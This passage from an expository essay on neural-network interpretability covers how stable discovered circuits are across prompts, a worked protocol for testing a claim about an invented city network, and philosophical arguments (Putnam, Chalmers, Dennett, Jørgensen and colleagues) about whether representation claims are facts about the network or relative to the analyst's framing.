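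Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report a circuit as stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples, though they call this threshold tentative. They also distinguish unstable results from results that no amount of data could settle. More data or a better approximation might stabilize a circuit, but neither would single out one of the many perfect explanations in their earlier XOR networks.

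Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a better approximation can make circuits more similar across samples of prompts. The standard method moves gradually from one input to another, averages the output's sensitivity to a connection along the way, and multiplies this average by the total change in the connection's activation. Their method weights the sensitivity at each step by the change in activation during that step. Across four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits it found were at least about as similar to one another as those from the standard method, and often more similar.

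Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap. In one case, patching in a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs in one sentence made the model favor singular verbs in another. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a single circuit for a whole task, because people can express the task in unlimited ways.

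This result and the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts can both be correct, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. An average over several templates can remain stable even if it describes none of them well. It is safer to test each template separately before making a claim about the task.

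Even a good explanation's error can vary between prompts. Wu and colleagues found some prompts on which a circuit's relative error was about 20, mainly because the full network's effect was close to zero. For example, if the network's preference for the right verb changes by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.021, the relative error is 20, although both changes are tiny.

These studies are about which connections matter, so they don't show that DAS results are equally unstable. A claim that the network represents the country somewhere could survive even if the circuit changed. But a claim about a particular site and rotation depends on a similar search, which the analyst can repeat on resampled pairs to see whether it finds the same site and rotation.

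Researchers have no standard set of checks for whether a claim survives a change of framing. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. It says statisticians could contribute, among other things, methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

### Checking one claim about the city network

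A short protocol for the invented network N illustrates these checks. The claim is still that k coordinates of one site carry the country for the original six cities, with all 144 pairs equally likely and a required IIA of 0.95. Each swap below has one predicted answer if the claim is true and another that would count against it.

| What changes | Source | Base question | Answer if the claim is true | Answer against the claim |
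|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival variable: the final answer | capital question about Madrid | What language is spoken where Lyon is? | Spanish | Madrid |
| Coarser variable: the language | Vienna | What is the capital of the country where Lyon is? | Vienna | Berlin |
| Finer variable: the city | Nice | Is Lyon on the coast? | no | yes |
| Wider range: small towns | Évora, in Portugal | What language is spoken where Lyon is? | Portuguese | French |

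**Rival variable.** The country and the final answer lead to the same prediction when the source and base contain the same question, so only the other 72 pairs can distinguish them. An overall IIA of 0.95 allows seven failures. If all seven fell among these 72 pairs, the score there would be only 0.90. The experimenter should therefore require 0.95 on the 72 pairs alone and count a lower score against the claim.

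**Coarser and finer variables.** The six cities can't separate country from language, so the experimenter has to add Vienna and Berlin. If Vienna's vector repeatedly produces "Berlin", the evidence favors language. To test the finer variable, the experimenter also needs a question that N can answer and that separates Lyon from Nice, such as whether the city is on the coast. A "yes" after the swap would mean that the swapped coordinates carry more than the country. The experimenter could then try fewer coordinates, and the claim would fail if no smaller set changed the country without also changing the answer about the coast. A "no" would support the claim only weakly, because N might answer that question from another site. Comparing the vectors for Lyon and Nice would help settle this.

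**Wider range.** Before using Évora as a source, the experimenter should check that N answers ordinary questions about it correctly. If N answers correctly but inserting Évora's vector leaves the answer at "French", then N finds Évora's country another way and the claim does not extend to that town. If N answers incorrectly, the swap may fail only because N hasn't learned the town's country. For a sample of 300 towns, the true score could still be 0.94 after an IIA of 0.98 on 1,000 fresh swaps. Ruling out a true score below 0.95 would require about 2,050 swaps, using the simple margin and a number of swaps fixed in advance. The experimenter should score each new wording of the questions separately, since swaps may work with one template and fail with another.

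**Reweighted pairs.** This step needs no new swaps if the experimenter has scored each kind of pair separately. Suppose IIA is 0.99 for language questions and 0.93 for capital questions. With equal numbers of both, the overall score is 0.96 and the claim passes. If 90% of the questions ask for a capital, the score is 0.936 and the claim fails. A reweighted score cannot be lower than the lowest group score, so the claim survives every reweighting of these groups if each group reaches 0.95. The experimenter has to name the groups in advance and divide the permitted error rate among them, because a search through enough small groups will find one that fails by chance. If the capital questions fail on fresh pairs, the next step is to look at the source cities. Failures mainly with Vienna would suggest that the variable is the language after all, while failures spread evenly over the cities would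 suggest a poor alignment or a second route by which N finds capitals.

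## Property of the network or product of the description: the positions

Such checks show under which framings a claim holds, but not whether a claim that depends on a framing describes the network or only the analyst's way of looking at it. Philosophers have argued about a similar question concerning computers and minds since the late 1980s: what must be true of a physical object for it to run a particular program?

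### A rock that runs every program

On one view, an object runs a program only if its physical states match the program's states step by step. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that almost anything meets this condition. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to be organized in the right way, for instance by running the right program. Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument and then answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

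A simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing a rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can label its states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as s₁ to s₇. If we define state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and state b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through abababa, which matches the machine's sequence. The same method works for any machine without inputs, because we can group the rock's states afterward to match that machine's sequence. So if running the right program were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind.

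John Searle similarly claimed that, under a suitable mapping, the wall behind him runs WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that what a system computes depends on an observer and isn't part of its physics. If he is right, the claim that the network represents the country may be no better than the claim that the wall runs WordStar.

### Why matching causes requires a choice of parts

Chalmers replies that a program specifies what would happen as well as what does happen. A rule that A leads to B has to hold however the system got into A. Putnam's grouping covers only what the rock did in those seven minutes. With a little more sunlight at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. The grouping also leaves out states that never occurred, although a program has rules for those too.

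In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of a program, which is the sequence of states from a single run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. Even if it is true, it doesn't undermine the results of activation swaps, because a trace doesn't show what would happen if someone changed part of the state.

Requiring reliable transitions is a weaker condition than it sounds. Chalmers shows that an object implements every machine without inputs if it contains a clock, which reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The condition is only slightly stricter for machines with inputs. For example, a program might test whether each input is a prime number and then output 0 in either case. A device that always outputs 0 without testing anything counts as running this program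 if it has a dial and records its inputs.

Chalmers's solution is to divide the program's state into several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and every combination of their values must lead to the right next state. A swap imposes the same requirement when it combines a site from one input with the rest of the network's state from another. A fake implementation could meet this requirement only if every part recorded the complete state of all the parts at every step. With three parts, such a system would triple in size with each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers concludes that no realistic object runs a complex program by accident.

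The reply depends on what counts as a part. Chalmers stipulates that the parts are separate regions of the system, but he admits that this may exclude genuine implementations. For example, a computer with virtual memory moves a value to wherever there is free space, so no fixed region holds it. But if any grouping of the system's overall states can count as a part, the requirement no longer rules out the fake implementations. Chalmers leaves open how far the requirement can be relaxed.

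In the two-pairs experiment, DAS found a perfect match in rotated coordinates of the trained network, while the search through groups of neurons did little better than guessing. The DAS result is evidence that the network computes both comparisons if its parts can be rotated coordinates, but the search found no sign of this if the parts have to be groups of neurons. Requiring the causal structure to match can't decide between these answers, because we have to choose the parts before we can check whether their causal structure matches.

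Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, raises the related problem that one system can implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts that this can happen. He thinks descriptions of what a system computes are observer-relative only in the weak sense that an observer can choose among several, and that whether the chosen description is accurate is objective. If one machine ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, he would consider attributing mental properties to the pair of machine and program instead of to the machine alone.

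### Implementation relative to permitted re-descriptions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues replace the requirement of separate regions with an explicit choice. The analyst first re-describes the network N with an invertible function φ, which gives it new variables without losing information. The analyst then groups, merges or drops those variables, as in any constructive abstraction. If the result is the high-level model H, the network implements H relative to the class C of permitted functions:

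$$N \text{ implements } H \text{ relative to } C \iff H \text{ is a constructive abstraction of } \varphi(N) \text{ for some } \varphi \in C$$

Enlarging C can add implementations but never remove one. If C contains only the function that leaves every neuron unchanged, the parts are groups of neurons, much like the separate regions Chalmers required. If C contains all rotations, the parts are the ones DAS can find. If C contains every invertible function, the definition becomes trivial under mild assumptions, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

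Geiger and colleagues consider avoiding this triviality by narrowing the class, allowing only "natural" parts, or relying on a separate theory of what the parts represent. They build none of these into the definition, because they start from the interventionist view that explaining something means knowing what would happen if we changed it. Even a very strange φ provides that knowledge, since it specifies which operation on the network produces each result that H predicts and lets the analyst change one variable while leaving the others alone.

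They also point out that people often welcome similar theorems, which show that any agent that behaves successfully enough must have some corresponding internal structure. These theorems don't show how the agent stores that structure or whether the agent uses it to represent anything.

A strange re-description usually lacks explanatory value, which Geiger and colleagues connect with prediction. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, but they want to know how it will handle other inputs and how further training will change it. Often nobody has defined exactly what the task includes.

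Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, "same" or "different". We might say the child compares each pair and then compares the results. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

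The prediction works only if arrows affect the same internal state as faces did. We have some reason to expect this if the system itself uses the analyst's variable, but very little if the analyst constructed the variable through a complicated function that fits the original inputs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this may partly justify the focus on linear maps, but they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task.

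Their account separates two questions that Putnam's argument combined: whether N implements H, and whether H explains what N does. Under an unrestricted class, the claim that N implements H is usually true but uninformative, while the claim that H explains what N does is justified only if it predicts new cases. This makes the triviality theorem less alarming, but it also means that the definition is not enough to determine which attributions are worth making. Without a general rule for choosing C, the analyst has to show in each case that the chosen re-description predicts something it didn't already contain.

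### Patterns that save effort

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett used compression and prediction to answer the more general question of when a pattern is real. On his view, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that uses it and is shorter than a list of every item. The description can be wrong about some items. Two people can also find different patterns in the same data, accept different amounts of error, and both predict successfully.

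For example, a hypothetical network might name the main language of each of 1,000 cities, choosing from 50 languages. A complete list of its answers takes about 5,600 bits. Someone who knows each city's country could record one language for each of 100 countries, which takes about 560 bits and gets 96% of the answers right. Someone else could record one language for each of 300 regions, which takes about 1,700 bits and gets 99.5% right. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, and choosing between them means choosing between brevity and accuracy. If the network answered at random, neither person could find a description much shorter than the list.

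The test also shows what is wrong with the claim that a wall runs WordStar. The mapping must assign a WordStar state to each state of the wall. To find the assignment for the next second, we would have to run WordStar on a computer and copy the result. The mapping therefore contains the whole run, so it compresses nothing, and the wall contributes no information about what WordStar will do next. A claim about a neural network would have the same defect if its alignment map needed a separate entry for every input.

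Dennett's test is less helpful for deciding what happens inside a network. The two descriptions of the 1,000 answers concern only the output, and a network could produce these answers without a variable for the country or the region. To support a claim about the inside, a description must also compress the results of swaps. The high-level model with Country does this in the eight-city example, where a short table of languages and capitals predicts all 256 results.

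### Deciding what counts as setting a variable

James Woodward, one of the main defenders of the interventionist view, proposed criteria for variables in *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016). Among other things, we should be able to set a variable through a well-defined intervention and independently of the other variables, and its effects should not depend on how we set it. Total cholesterol fails the last requirement, as does Language once the city network has to name the capital for Vienna and Berlin. In both cases, the analyst proposes the variable, but whether it meets the requirement depends on the patient's body or the network. The criteria rule out bad variables but may leave more than one good set.

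They also assume that we can tell when someone has set a variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how easily this assumption makes a causal claim impossible to refute. In its opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, and his data fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the average of A at 0. If B caused A, the average would become 2.5.

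Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes to 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that leaves A unchanged, she takes the result as confirmation of her model. She would have rejected the experiment, rather than the model, if the result had been different.

Sofia's rule seems reasonable because an intervention on B is supposed to leave everything else in the model alone except through B's effects. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that her circular rule follows, for any action that changes the data, from four plausible requirements:

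- An action counts as an intervention if it produces exactly what the model predicts for that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the analyst includes.
- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates statistical dependencies that the model rules out.

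To make the model refutable, the analyst has to give up at least one requirement. One option is to accept only the simplest action that achieves an intervention, but then whether the model is refuted depends on what "simplest" means. In an example from the paper, a person can go to one of three positions on the left or three on the right. Two of the left positions give a reward, and the third, which is the nearest, gives a penalty. The model predicts that going left gives a reward two times out of three. This is right if the simplest way to go left is to choose a left position at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always gets a penalty.

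Jørgensen and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a causal representation. A representation is a set of quantities calculated from low-level data, such as pixels. It is causal, relative to a set of interventions and a rule for recognizing them, if some causal model of those quantities correctly predicts the result of every action that the rule counts as one of the interventions. No single causal representation is the "true" one under this definition. Some are useless, such as a quantity that is always 0, so the analyst needs further criteria.

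The definition still excludes a great deal. In a simplified model, raising LDL by 1 raises a heart disease score by 2, and raising HDL by 1 lowers it by 1. Jørgensen and colleagues consider interventions that raise either total cholesterol or the disease score by 1. They count an action as such an intervention if it gives that quantity the intended distribution, whatever else it changes. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, fitted to the ordinary data, predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5, but raising it through LDL raises the score by 2. A fitted model in which heart disease causes total cholesterol predicts that raising the score by 1 raises the total by about 0.17, but raising the score by 1 through LDL raises the total by 0.5. Neither model correctly predicts the effects of all these interventions, so under this rule the two quantities are not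 a causal representation.

In most sciences, researchers who translate high-level interventions into low-level ones must still decide which actions count as the low-level interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an exception. Engineers build a network as a causal model with known connections, so setting an activation is a clearly defined intervention.

This removes the doubt about activations, but we still have to decide which activations count as setting Country to Spain. In DAS, this is done by adjusting a rotation until the swaps produce the predicted answers. That is uncomfortably similar to Sofia's rule, except that a single rotation has to work for all the pairs, including those the analyst holds back for testing. DAS can therefore fail, as it did when used to find the identity of the first object in the two-pairs network. If the analyst could use any map, however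 complicated, this protection would largely disappear.

### Relative, arbitrary and false

A skeptic can argue that representing X is a feature of the analyst's description and not a fact about the network, because whether a network represents X depends on the framing, and the analyst chooses the framing. This argument combines three claims that need separate support.

| Claim about the verdict | Meaning | What would establish it |
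|---|---|---|
| It is relative | it can change with the framing, even if the network stays the same | two framings with different verdicts |
| It is arbitrary | there is no reason to prefer the framing behind it to one with a different verdict | rival framings that are equally good for the purpose |
| It is false | the network doesn't do what the claim says under the stated framing | failed swaps under that framing |

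A verdict that depends on the permitted maps need not be arbitrary. In the small network whose hidden units are rotated by 20 degrees, exact abstraction fails for single units but holds for rotated coordinates. The analyst chose only the coordinates, and the network's weights determined both results. If we rewired the network to output its first input and ignore the second, swaps in the same rotated coordinates would match the high-level model in only 12 of the 16 base-source pairs. We also have a reason to prefer the rotated coordinates, because they let us control each input separately and the single units do not.

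*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) draws a similar lesson about causal claims in general. It concludes that because causality is relative to a model, it is particularly important to justify the model one chooses. This advice assumes that some models are better than others.

A relative verdict can still be true. A network's accuracy depends on the test set, but the figure for each set is true of the network. Similarly, the verdicts on "the site carries the language" differ for six cities and for eight, but they don't contradict each other because they are made under different framings.

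The skeptic can conclude that attributions are arbitrary, and not just relative to a framing, only if every framing that supports an attribution has an equally good alternative that doesn't. The theorem about unrestricted maps shows that there are maps under which incompatible algorithms fit the same network, but it doesn't show that these maps are equally good. A map that predicts how the network handles new inputs is better for most purposes than one that only reproduces the results the analyst used to build it.

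The premise is true in some cases. Two of the XOR formulas that fit the same small network differed only in exchanging the values 0 and 1. If we only want to predict the swaps, we have no reason to prefer either formula. But choosing one arbitrarily doesn't make that formula false, just as a length in meters isn't false because we could have given it in feet.

To conclude that these claims are false because they are relative, the skeptic must also assume that a genuine fact about a network can't depend on anything outside it. This assumption excludes too much. Applied to a key, it would rule out the fact that the key fits a lock, since that depends on the lock too. It would also rule out facts about a network's accuracy or whether it solves a task, since the weights don't specify which task we mean.

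A more careful skeptic could reply that accuracy is openly relative, whereas "the network represents the country" sounds like a claim about the network alone, true under any framing. This objection succeeds against anyone who means the sentence that way, because the swaps tested a relation between the network and a framing, and so don't support a claim that leaves the framing out. To show that the absolute claim is false, and not just unsupported, the skeptic would also have to argue that representation is always relative to some framing. Even if that argument succeeds, the claim with all six terms stated remains true, because it is already relative to a framing.

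The skeptic's comparison with Searle's wall fails for a similar reason. An analyst can choose the high-level model, the permitted maps, the inputs and the required score before testing a network, and the network can still fail the test. The mapping for the wall always succeeds because someone writes it after seeing what the wall did. If we had to fix the mapping by 12:00 and then type a letter, we would have no reason to expect the wall's state at 12:01 to map to the right character.
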